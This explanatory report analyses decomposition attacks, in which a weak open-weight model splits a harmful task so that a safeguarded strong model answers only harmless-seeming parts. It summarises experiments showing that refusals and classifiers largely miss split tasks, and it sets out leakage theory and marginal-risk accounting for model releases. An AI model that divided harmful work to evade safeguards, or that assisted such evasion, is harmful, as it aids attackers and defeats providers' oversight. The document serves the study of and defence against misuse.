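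The weakness of the security tests is again that the strong models did not refuse the tasks by default. With only their providers' safeguards in place, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 Cybench tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 25. They refused only after the researchers added an instruction forbidding such tasks. The researchers also included this instruction with every request from the weak model, so the strong models helped it even under the stricter rule. But a person using the ordinary services could have got many of the solutions by asking for them directly.

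The biology part of the study does not have this flaw, because GPT-5.5's own safeguards blocked nearly all the harmful requests. In this part, a language model graded written answers from 0 to 100 against an expert's criteria. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 on its own, 75.3 with the supporting software, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. The software added 13 points and the strong model about 8. Some of the software's gain may have come from information it gave the weak model about the grading criteria.

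The 8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance because the average covers 200 answers, although they came from only 40 different prompts. The gains were largest where the work overlapped with legitimate science and small or absent where a request revealed a harmful purpose more directly, which fits the basic account of when splitting helps. Russinovich and colleagues warn that higher-scoring text may not translate into real-world capability.

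### Refusals by the newest agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested still newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with their ordinary safety settings. The 253 tasks cover harms such as fraud, data theft and tampering with records inside a simulated company. GPT-4o divided each task into parts, and a single agent then carried out all the parts with no memory of the earlier ones.

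Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split into parts, they refused at some point in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks, and their rate of complete success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Three safety classifiers judged about 97% of the separate parts harmless, so this experiment is closer to the pure case than the biology questions were.

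Kothamasu and colleagues had a single agent do every part of each task, and the model that divided the tasks was not a weak open-weight one, so their experiment does not test a weak and a strong model together. As a control, they gave the undivided tasks to a small Llama 3.1 model that no longer refuses, and it completed none. A better comparison is Qwen3-Coder-30B, the smallest of the seven agents, which completed 32.0% of the tasks when it received them in parts. The other six scored 11 to 36 percentage points higher, which gives a rough idea of how much a stronger agent adds once the work is divided.

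The newest models were not the most successful. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer of the divided tasks than the older and smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the records of the runs, the researchers blamed overthinking. Jones and colleagues had predicted that pairs would become more successful as models improved, though a more capable model does not always do better at a given set of tasks.

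### Gaps in the testing

In all these experiments, the strong model helps during the task. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) instead trained an open-weight model on harmless outputs from a safeguarded one. In one hazardous field, this closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted strong model.

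The newest strong models that these researchers paired with a weak one are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok-4.3, which Russinovich and colleagues used only for biology. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have results only as single agents. The newest of Google's strong models in the pairings is Gemini 2.5, and no pairing includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newest pairs also don't use the strongest open-weight models as the weak partner. Russinovich and colleagues used none larger than 31 billion parameters, although results with GLM-5 had already shown that a capable open-weight model may need little help from a partner. None of these researchers repeated the image and persuasion tests of 2024, so the evidence for those kinds of misuse still comes from that year's models.

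## Why can refusal not rule this out?

A strong model can refuse only the requests it receives, and someone who divides a harmful task well never sends it a harmful one. The developer could train the model to refuse more, but honest users would then lose some of the help they get now. The argument has four steps:

1. People can build some harmful results from parts that a provider permits.
2. Those parts also have legitimate uses.
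3. A filter that sees one part alone cannot know what the person wants it for.
4. A provider that wants to block the harmful result therefore has to block some legitimate requests as well.

If these steps hold, refusal cannot guarantee that a strong model never contributes to harm. They do not show how many harmful tasks people can divide this way, or how much harm refusal still prevents.

### Forbidden results from permitted parts

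In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues described a filter as a rule that checks whether each text belongs to a set *P* of permitted texts. The filter passes on any text in *P* and replaces any other with a permitted text, such as an apology. Even a filter that never makes a mistake guarantees only that each text it outputs belongs to *P*.

That guarantee does not extend to what a person assembles from several texts. A text can be forbidden even if every part of it is permitted. In the extreme case, the parts are single letters, which any useful model must be able to produce. The person can also ask for each part in a separate conversation, so the filter checks it without access to the other parts or to how they will be arranged. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt.

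The example of letters also shows the limits of the argument. Getting single letters from a model helps nobody, because a person who can arrange them into the forbidden text already knows the text. A useful part has to be large enough to save the person real work but still look harmless.

A provider could in principle approve a fixed list of answers and check every combination of them, but a list of only 1,000 answers has about 166 million combinations of three and 8 trillion combinations of five. The model would also become little more than a lookup table.

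In the same paper, Glukhov and colleagues argue that a filter may be unable to judge even a single part of the work if that part is a computer program. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour falls into a given category. The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, as they acknowledge, but virus detection shows that the problem is hard on real computers too. This limit matters less when someone splits the work, because even a filter that could determine exactly what each program did could not determine what the person planned to do with it.

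### What the weak model adds

In the 2023 argument, splitting harmful work succeeds only if the filtered model permits every part that the person cannot produce alone. Jones and colleagues relaxed this condition by adding a weak model, so the strong model has to permit only the parts that the weak model cannot do.

A person who has only the strong model, and no relevant skill, can complete a harmful task only if the strong model can and will do every part. If the person also has the weak model, the strong model has to do only the parts that the weak model cannot. Refusal therefore stops the person only if every way of dividing the task leaves some part that the weak model cannot do and the strong model will not do. As weak models improve, fewer such parts remain, even if the strong model's refusals never change.

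To stop a task whose malicious parts are all easy, the provider would have to refuse the hard, harmless parts. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model whose only skill is explaining information well, for instance by summarising server logs. It could help a weak model by simplifying complicated material enough for that model to use. The same summaries could help a developer fix bugs or notice an intruder, so a provider that withheld them would also weaken people's defences.

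### Measuring what a permitted answer gives away

In 2025, Glukhov and colleagues distinguished two kinds of adversary. One, the "security adversary", wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each prompt *q* has a set *T* of forbidden outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the answer is in *T* and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if the adversary scores 0 on every prompt, which is roughly what jailbreak tests check.

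An "inferential adversary" wants to reach a forbidden conclusion and does not care whether any single answer is forbidden. The more their confidence in that conclusion grows, the more they succeed. They can therefore learn a great deal even from a model that never gives a forbidden answer.

To measure this, Glukhov and colleagues compare the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before and after consulting the model:

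leakage = *p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before)

With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98, when a belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but only 0.009 × ln 9, or about 0.02, when it rises from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs have grown ninefold, so the logarithm alone would give them the same leakage. Multiplying by *p*_after makes the measure small for a person who still has almost no idea of the answer.

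In one of the paper's biology examples, the weak model first gave the correct answer a probability of 10% and a wrong answer a higher one. After the strong model answered three background questions, the correct answer's probability rose to 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25. Leakage counts only increases in confidence in forbidden answers. If the replies had made the weak model confident in a wrong answer instead, the provider would have had no reason to object.

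Small leaks can add up to a large one. For example, if the forbidden knowledge is a random four-digit code and each reply reveals one digit, four replies can reveal the whole code.

| Digits known | Chance of guessing the code | Leakage since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 9.21 |

One digit of a four-digit code is almost useless to a stranger, but it completes the code for someone who already has the other three. The reply that gives them the last digit leaks ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. A filter that blocked only digits useful to a stranger would let all four through.

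Privacy researchers faced the same problem with databases. A combination of ordinary attributes could identify someone even after names were deleted. They responded with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much each answer reveals about any one person. Glukhov and colleagues borrow this approach for language models.

### An experiment from 2024

Glukhov and colleagues tested their idea on 744 multiple-choice questions that had each triggered at least one safety classifier. The questions came from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Brown and colleagues later used as their starting point. Small open-weight models such as Mistral 7B split the questions and sent up to six requests to a larger model, usually one with 70 or 72 billion parameters. Filters screened the requests and replies, and the small model received nothing if a filter flagged either one.

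On average, splitting the questions leaked more information than PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another, and triggered the filters less often. In a smaller experiment in Glukhov and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the leakage per biology question was 0.95 ± 0.22 for splitting with Mistral 7B and 0.43 ± 0.12 for PAIR. For chemistry, the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

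In the published experiment, splitting also kept its advantage against a version of Llama 3.1 70B that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. That training cut the model's score on the biology part of WMDP from 81.9% to 44.2%, and its score on a general knowledge test from 82.4% to 76.0%.

The models are now old, and the questions are a weak substitute for dangerous ones, since experts had not considered them explicitly dangerous. The researchers also compared each result with the small model's own first answer, so some of the gain may have come simply from working through sub-questions. This is why the single-model controls in other experiments matter.

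### Limits for many requests

Suppose a provider wants a guarantee. In the 2025 framework, it sets a limit ε on the average leakage from one request. The limit has to hold for every request a person could make and every prior belief the provider considers possible, including the beliefs of someone who already has the other pieces. Glukhov and colleagues then prove that

total leakage from *k* requests ≤ *k*ε + *D*

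where *D* is an extra term for dependence between the replies. *D* is zero if, given what the adversary believed beforehand, the replies are independent of one another or fully determined. In the example of the code, the limit for one request would have to be at least 2.30, and four times that is 9.21, the total in the table.

With a limit of 0.05 per request, 20 requests can leak up to 1.0 in the independent case, though 20 badly chosen questions might reveal nothing. For someone choosing between four equally likely options, a leakage of 0.05 raises confidence in the right answer from 25% to just under 30%, and a leakage of 1.0 raises it to about 83%. To keep the total at 0.05, a provider would have to limit each of the 20 requests to 0.0025.

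The provider must apply the same limit to every request because, under the theory's assumptions, it cannot connect one conversation with another. Monitoring that keeps a record of earlier requests relaxes this assumption but has its own limits.

### What honest users would lose

Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to enforce such a limit. The provider returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise. If the most revealing request would leak 1.0 and the limit is 0.05, *t* has to be 5%, so an honest user also gets an answer only one time in 20. To keep the total for 20 independent requests at 0.05, the provider could answer only one request in 400.

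Nobody would use such a service, but empty replies are only one possible defence, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for every defence that keeps leakage below the limit. An honest user can learn at most the leakage limit plus two other amounts from a reply. The first is the part of the honest user's question that the answer to the malicious question would leave open. The second is whatever the reply would teach the malicious user about permitted answers. The bound is the smallest value this sum takes for any malicious question and prior belief.

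Limiting what a model reveals about dangerous pathogens costs a historian asking about medieval trade little, because that information doesn't help answer the question. But a vaccine researcher's question may be nearly the same as a forbidden one. The researcher can then learn little more than the provider is willing to let an attacker learn, unless the reply mainly supports permitted conclusions.

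### How well do the steps hold?

There is good evidence that people can build some harmful results from permitted parts, but this does not work for every task. Glukhov and colleagues found questions that could not be usefully divided because the answer was a single fact, such as the concentration at which a gas becomes dangerous. The weak model's "sub-question" was then simply the original question. Splitting failed on many cybersecurity questions because they depended on a long piece of code, and the weak model left it out of its sub-questions, so the strong model lacked the code it needed. A more capable weak model could include the code, but it still could not split a question whose answer is a single fact. Splitting also helps little when the core of a task is both hard and plainly malicious. Nobody has measured what share of serious harm depends on such a core.

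The amount of honest work that depends on the same parts varies by field, and cybersecurity is a difficult case. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that simply refusing certain topics is inadequate there, because the same help can support both defence and attack. It proposes judging prompts on several dimensions of that trade-off instead. In other fields, a hard step may have so few legitimate users that a provider can refuse to help with it with little harm to honest work, or help only people whose work it has checked.

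It is hard to tell a user's purpose from a single request, partly because so few users have harmful aims. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for a certain kind of script has a harmful aim, and the harmful requests look like all the others. A provider that refused them all would turn away 9,999 honest people for each harmful one. Even if harmful users were ten times as likely as honest ones to phrase the request in a particular way, only about one in 1,000 people who used that phrasing would have a harmful aim.

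In practice, the parts of a divided task often contain clues to its harmful purpose. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half of the sub-questions in the biology experiment, but safety classifiers judged nearly all the separate parts harmless in the later tests with whole agents. A filter's chance of catching the misuse therefore depends on how many clues remain after someone has divided the task.

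In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models no efficient filter can tell certain adversarial prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model and that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their result concerns requests that really are harmful. When the work is split, the strong model receives a reasonable request, so even a model with excellent judgment would have good reason to help.

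Some leaked information adds nothing to the danger because it is already public. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and unaligned open-weight models were enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests. The leakage measure is relative to what the adversary already knows, so if the adversary is a small model without a search engine, a textbook fact can count as a serious leak even though anyone could have looked it up.

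The theory also requires the provider to list the forbidden knowledge and decide what people might already believe. Both are easy for a multiple-choice test, where there is one correct answer and researchers can read off the model's confidence. They are much harder for a task such as writing malicious software, where the forbidden answers are all the programs that would work. Choosing which prior beliefs to allow for is also awkward, because someone evenly torn between two options may need only one ordinary fact to decide, and that fact then leaks ln 2, or about 0.69. With a limit of 0.05, counting such people as possible adversaries would force the provider to withhold the fact most of the time, but leaving them out means the guarantee no longer covers the people closest to causing harm.

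These objections make the 2025 framework hard to use as a practical safety standard. They weaken the basic argument less, because it depends only on some tasks having easy malicious parts and useful harmless ones.

### Can refusal become more precise?

The burden of refusals on honest users can be reduced, because some of today's refusals are mistakes. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that refusal training can teach a model to react to surface features and refuse harmless questions near a hazardous topic, and proposes training the model on both a refusal and the hazardous answer to the same question. A model trained this way still refused hazardous questions, but its refusals spread much less to nearby harmless material.

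Refusing only hazardous questions clearly helps honest users, but it doesn't prevent someone from splitting up harmful work. A model that does this perfectly will still answer every harmless sub-question, including those from a person who means to combine the answers. An over-cautious model may block some of those combinations by accident.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusals based on the apparent intent of a prompt are brittle, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where a detailed answer may be dangerous even if a general one is safe. OpenAI instead trained models to judge the safety of their own output and to give as much help as is safe. This approach fits the idea of leakage better than a choice between answering and refusing, because the model can limit how much detail it reveals.

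OpenAI used this method for GPT-5, but a weak model still gained from GPT-5's help in Brown and colleagues' biology experiment. Leaving out dangerous detail protects only against answers that are dangerous in themselves, and a detailed answer to a harmless sub-question may contain nothing to leave out.

### What refusal still achieves

Refusal matters most when the malicious part of a task is hard. In the earlier example, the strong model succeeds at the harmless part 90% of the time. If it were willing to do the malicious part and succeeded at it equally often, it would complete the whole task 81% of the time. Because it refuses, the person has to use the weak model for the malicious part. If that part is easy, the pair still succeeds 72% of the time, so refusal lowers the success rate by only 9 percentage points. If that part is hard, the pair succeeds 4.5% of the time, so refusal lowers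 the success rate by more than 76 points.

Splitting also lowers accuracy, as it did for GPT-4.1 on questions that GPT-4.1 would answer directly. On the 50 biology questions, Qwen2.5-7B got only 45% to 51% right with GPT-5's help, although three strong models that did not refuse had all given the same answer to each question. If the pair guessed among the four options whenever it could not work out the answer, it worked out between 27% and 34% of the answers. Pairs with more capable weak models lost less accuracy.

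The person also has to obtain a second model, plan the division, send more requests and put the results together. A determined person can automate much of this, but someone acting on impulse may not bother. Someone who only asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly would have got almost nothing. None of these experiments measured how many people give up at that point.

More filtering can reduce direct misuse further without ending it. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested a range of models with increasingly strong filters. The estimated rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computation, then levelled off above zero. This result doesn't cover split work, in which the strong model does only the harmless half of a job and so produces no harmful outputs.

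## How does this change the risk of releasing a model?

The risk of releasing a model depends partly on the other models people can use, so a developer cannot measure it by testing the new model alone. In the 2024 code task, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded on its own, but it raised the success rate of someone who already had Llama 2 70B from 3.3% to 42.7%.

### Three definitions of safety

Jones and colleagues define a model as safe if it cannot do the harmful task itself. They also consider calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce malicious output. They find this second definition too strict, because a spell-checker would count as unsafe for correcting a threatening letter. They also find it too lax, because a new strong model would count as safe even if people could combine it with today's open-weight models to do unprecedented harm.

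Their own definition avoids the first problem but not the second, since a strong model that refuses a task cannot accomplish it alone. They therefore suggest treating safety as a property of the model ecosystem, meaning all the models a person can use at a given time.

A third definition follows from this suggestion. A release is safe if it adds little risk to what is already possible with the models and tools people have. The added amount is the release's marginal risk. The three definitions disagree about some simple cases:

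| Case | Cannot do the harmful task | Never produces harmful output | Adds little risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Strong model that refuses every harmful request | Safe | Safe | Unsafe if it greatly helps an available weak model |
| Weak model that complies but lacks the skill | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe if an available strong model can supply the skill |
| Capable model that complies, when people already have an equivalent | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

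The third definition gives the right result for the release of the capable model that complies, because withholding a copy of a model people already have would prevent little harm. But it does not measure the total risk, which may still be unacceptable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model's safety depends on the setting in which it is used, even when nobody combines it with another model. For example, a phishing email can look like ordinary office mail, such as a request to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which models should refuse to produce because it is harmful no matter how it is used.

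The model itself still matters under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. On the code task, Opus succeeded far more often with some weak models than with others, so two weak models can carry very different risks in the same setting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons matter, and they recommend assessing marginal risk against existing models and other technology.

They reported that their earlier work with other researchers had found a low marginal risk from open models in automated vulnerability detection, and a substantial one in non-consensual sexual images. The finding on vulnerabilities may no longer hold. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 result in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at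 roughly $1,000 each. The result does not measure how much GLM-5.3 added to what closed models or human experts could do, but it is a good reason to repeat the comparison.

### Are textbooks unsafe too?

The third definition may seem too broad. A chemistry textbook or a search engine can also help a weak model with the hard part of a harmful task, but few people would call either unsafe.

Marginal risk is the change in risk that one decision would cause. Another chemistry textbook adds almost none, because many others already contain the same facts. The first search engine may have added a noticeable amount, but it also helped a great many people with honest work. An increase in risk therefore does not settle whether a release is a mistake, because the developer also has to consider the benefits. The same applies to a strong model that helps with harmless tasks.

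Some of those benefits go to people who defend against misuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* said the company used GLM-5.2 because it could not get access to a sufficiently capable frontier model.

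Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If attackers adopt a new model within days and hospitals take a year, releasing it may do net harm for most of that year, even if defenders eventually gain more.

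### Calculating what a release adds

Let *R*(*M*) be the success rate on a given harmful task for a person who has the set of models *M* and uses them as well as they can. Let *S* be the strong model and *W* the weak one. A test of the strong model alone reports *R*(*S*). If the weak model is already available, the strong model's release adds

*R*(*S*, *W*) − *R*(*W*)

which is the misuse uplift. For Opus and Llama 2 70B on the code task, *R*(*S*) is 0%, but the release adds 42.7 − 3.3 = 39.4 percentage points.

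Access to another model cannot lower *R*, because a person can choose not to use it. A measured rate can still fall, as Mixtral's did slightly with Claude 3 Haiku's help, because an experiment tests a particular method of using the models. Apart from chance and grading errors, a measured rate is therefore a lower limit on *R*.

The 39.4 points also depend on which tools are assumed to be already available. The experiment compared the pair with the weak model alone, which had no access to a search engine or another strong model. If either would have helped with the harmless program, the true marginal risk of Opus was lower.

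### Who is responsible for the joint risk?

The same calculation gives a different result for the weak model, Llama 2 70B. Releasing it when Opus is already available adds 42.7 − 0 = 42.7 points.

| Order of release | First release adds | Second release adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, then Opus | 3.3 | 39.4 | 42.7 |
| Opus, then Llama 2 70B | 0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Whichever model comes first, the two increments add up to the total. But if each developer calculates its increment as though its model came second, the results are 39.4 and 42.7 points, which sum to 82.1. These two figures cannot be shares of blame, because both include the 39.4 points that appear only when people have both models, which makes their sum nearly twice the real total.

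The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total by averaging each model's increment over all the orders in which the models can be added. Here it assigns 19.7 points to Opus and 23.0 to Llama 2 70B, which add up to 42.7. The division is consistent, but it is a convention. It does not reflect which developer could have foreseen the combination or could reasonably have prevented it. It also does not reduce the responsibility of the person who chose to do harm.

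Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that responsibility becomes "extremely messy" once safety is no longer a property of a single model. They suggest that part of the answer is the principle of the least-cost avoider, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They say this could require companies that host models, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. This approach works poorly when the weak model runs on a private machine, because no company hosts it.

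Marginal risk is even harder to assign when one model can replace another. Suppose Llama 2 70B was already available and the three Claude 3 models then came out from least to most capable. The rates with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 39.0%, 39.3% and 42.7%, so Haiku would have added 35.7 percentage points, Sonnet 0.3 and Opus 3.4. This method assigns nearly all the added risk to whichever strong model comes out first and very little to its successors.

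This is a problem for any rule based only on increments. If a regulator allowed every release that added less than 5 points, ten releases that each added 4 would raise the success rate by 40 points without breaking the rule. An assessor therefore needs both the increment, which shows what withholding this model would prevent, and the total, which shows the overall risk.

### When the weak model improves

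A better weak model can raise the total risk while reducing the strong model's contribution to it. Replacing Llama 2 70B with Mistral 7B has this effect on the code task, and Mixtral is different again:

| Weak model | *R*(*W*) | *R*(*S*, *W*) with Opus | Opus adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 31.3 | 6.0 |

With Mistral 7B in place of Llama 2 70B, the total rises by 7 points and the contribution from Opus falls by 14. The rise in the total is only about 1.7 times the combined standard error, so chance could explain it, but the uplift formula, *v*(*s* − *w*), predicts the same pattern. If the weak model gets better at both parts of the task, *v* and the total, *sv*, both rise, but *w* also moves closer to *s*, so the uplift can fall.

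The developer of a strong model could therefore truthfully report that the model's marginal risk had fallen since last year, even though misuse had become easier. The marginal risk would have fallen because people needed the model less.

Mixtral does not fit the pattern of rising totals, which matters for release policies that compare models one at a time. Inc. Russia reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy in December 2026 that sorts its models by how they compare with the best open-weight and closed models in each dangerous field. If a model trails the best open-weight models, DeepSeek can publish its weights after standard checks. The conditions are stricter for a model that matches the best open-weight models, and strictest for one that matches the best closed models.

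Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible way to estimate what it adds by itself, but it can miss what the model adds when combined with another. Mistral 7B scored slightly below Mixtral on the code task, 24.3% to 25.3%, so it would have seemed to add nothing if Mixtral was already available. But for someone who also had Opus, Mistral 7B raised the best available rate from 31.3% to 49.7%.

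### Why an assessment goes out of date

An assessment of a strong model can become wrong when another developer releases a weak model, even if the strong model hasn't changed. If Llama 2 13B had been the only weak model available, testers would have found that Opus enabled a success rate of 4.0%. The release of Mistral 7B would then have raised that rate to 49.7%. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model remains in use, because any new release could create new risks.

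The two developers also have different options if someone later finds a dangerous combination. The provider of the strong model can tighten its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those options at release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the resulting risk of misuse from highly capable models as persistent and irreversible. The risk of publishing weights therefore depends on every strong model that people will later be able to pair with them, including models that do not exist yet.

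Withdrawing a strong model may achieve less than its developer hopes. If Opus had been withdrawn while Haiku stayed available, the rate with Llama 2 70B would have fallen only from 42.7% to 39.0%. Providers of similar models would have to act together to remove most of the uplift, and all their honest users would lose something.

The number of pairs to test grows quickly. Twenty strong models and 50 weak ones make 1,000 pairs, and each new strong model adds 50 more. The code task used 300 examples for each pair, so repeating it for all 1,000 would mean grading 300,000 outputs for a single kind of harm. Combinations of three models would add many more.

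A developer can avoid testing some pairs of models by first testing its strong model with the safeguards switched off. If the model cannot do the hard part of a task even then, a weaker partner will probably not be able to get that part from it. The strong model's score without refusals is a rough upper limit on what the pair can achieve. The pair can exceed this limit if the weak model has tools or information that the strong one lacks, and can fall far below it if the malicious part of the task is too hard for the weak model. A low score rules out many pairs at once, so the developer can focus paired tests on the tasks where the strong model scores high.

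Developers may not want to find out whether their model can be misused through innocent requests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that finds its model producing dangerous text can train it to stop, and so avoid bad publicity. But if the company finds a harmful use made up of innocent requests, it may have no fix and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. For this reason they recommend that outside testers lead the search for such uses.

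### How far open-weight models lag behind

The gap between the best closed and open-weight models affects both what a weak model can do alone and how much a strong one can add. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

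In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Its testers gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the networks, which require a long series of steps, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

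The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model that month and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. In the newest estimate, published in October 2026, Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

| Date of estimate | Source | Capability measured | Lag |
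|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is much shorter than the one year that Epoch AI estimated in November 2024, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*, though Epoch AI has since changed how it measures capability. There has been no clear trend since 2025. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the general gap had widened slightly.

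These averages hide differences between tasks. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI's estimate may instead overstate the gap, because its testers did not tune the open-weight models to get their best performance.

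The largest open-weight models also need more computing power than most people have at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. For someone with only one ordinary computer, the gap between the weak and the strong model is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

### Is a narrow gap safer than a wide one?

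The strong model adds little when the gap between the two models is very narrow or very wide. In the following invented example, the strong model solves the hard, harmless part of a task 90% of the time, and only the weak model changes.

| Weak model | Solves harmless part | Solves malicious part | Weak model alone | Pair | Strong model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0% | 10% | 0% | 9% | 9 points |
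| Moderately behind | 5% | 80% | 4% | 72% | 68 points |
| Almost level | 80% | 95% | 76% | 85.5% | 9.5 points |

The strong model's marginal risk is about the same in the first and last rows, but for different reasons. When the weak model is far behind, misuse rarely succeeds with or without the strong model's help. When the weak model is almost level, misuse usually succeeds without that help, so the strong model's refusals protect almost nobody. The pairing matters most when the weak model's ability is between these extremes.

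Brown and colleagues found a partly similar pattern on biology questions, where GPT-5 added less to the more capable Qwen models. A lag of several months can correspond to any row of the table, depending on the task. The gap is already closed for work that open-weight models mastered a year ago, but it may still be wide for the hardest exploits.

The lag also limits how long a strong model adds to the risk. If open-weight models reach the same ability six months later, releasing the strong model brings a given kind of misuse forward by about six months. The release could also shorten the lag, since Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that a weak model can improve by training on a strong one's harmless outputs.

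AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. For tasks that divide well, this preparation time may be shorter than the lag, because a person who pairs today's strong model with a weak one gets part of the new capability immediately. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If open-weight models take longer to catch up this time, defenders will have more time before a weak model alone has these capabilities, but the strong model may add more to a pair.

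### From success rates to expected harm

A rise in the success rate on a test is not a rise in harm. A simple estimate of the expected harm in a year is

*H* = *N* × *R* × *q* × *L*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *R* the success rate, *q* the chance that a successful output leads to real damage, and *L* the average damage when it does. The experiments measure only *R*.

A developer that ranks its risks by uplift alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to write flawed code, and one working program in 200 causes damage. An uplift of 39.4 percentage points then produces 394 more working programs and about two more damaging incidents a year. Suppose another kind of misuse has only ten attempts a year and an uplift of 4 points, with the same chance of damage. This adds only 0.002 incidents a year, but if each does 10,000 times as much damage, the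 added harm is about ten times greater than from the flawed code.

A release can change the other terms as well. It may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which raises *N*, or help defenders catch malicious code, which lowers *q*. On the code task, the success rate with Llama 2 70B rises about thirteenfold when Opus becomes available. With *N* and *L* unchanged, defenders would have to reduce *q*, the chance that a working program causes damage, by the same factor to keep the expected harm from rising.

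A perfect score on a realistic test still leaves most of the formula unknown. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A success typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

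AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures their abilities but not what they would agree to do for a customer. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is needed to estimate marginal risk.

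## Has this been seen outside the laboratory?

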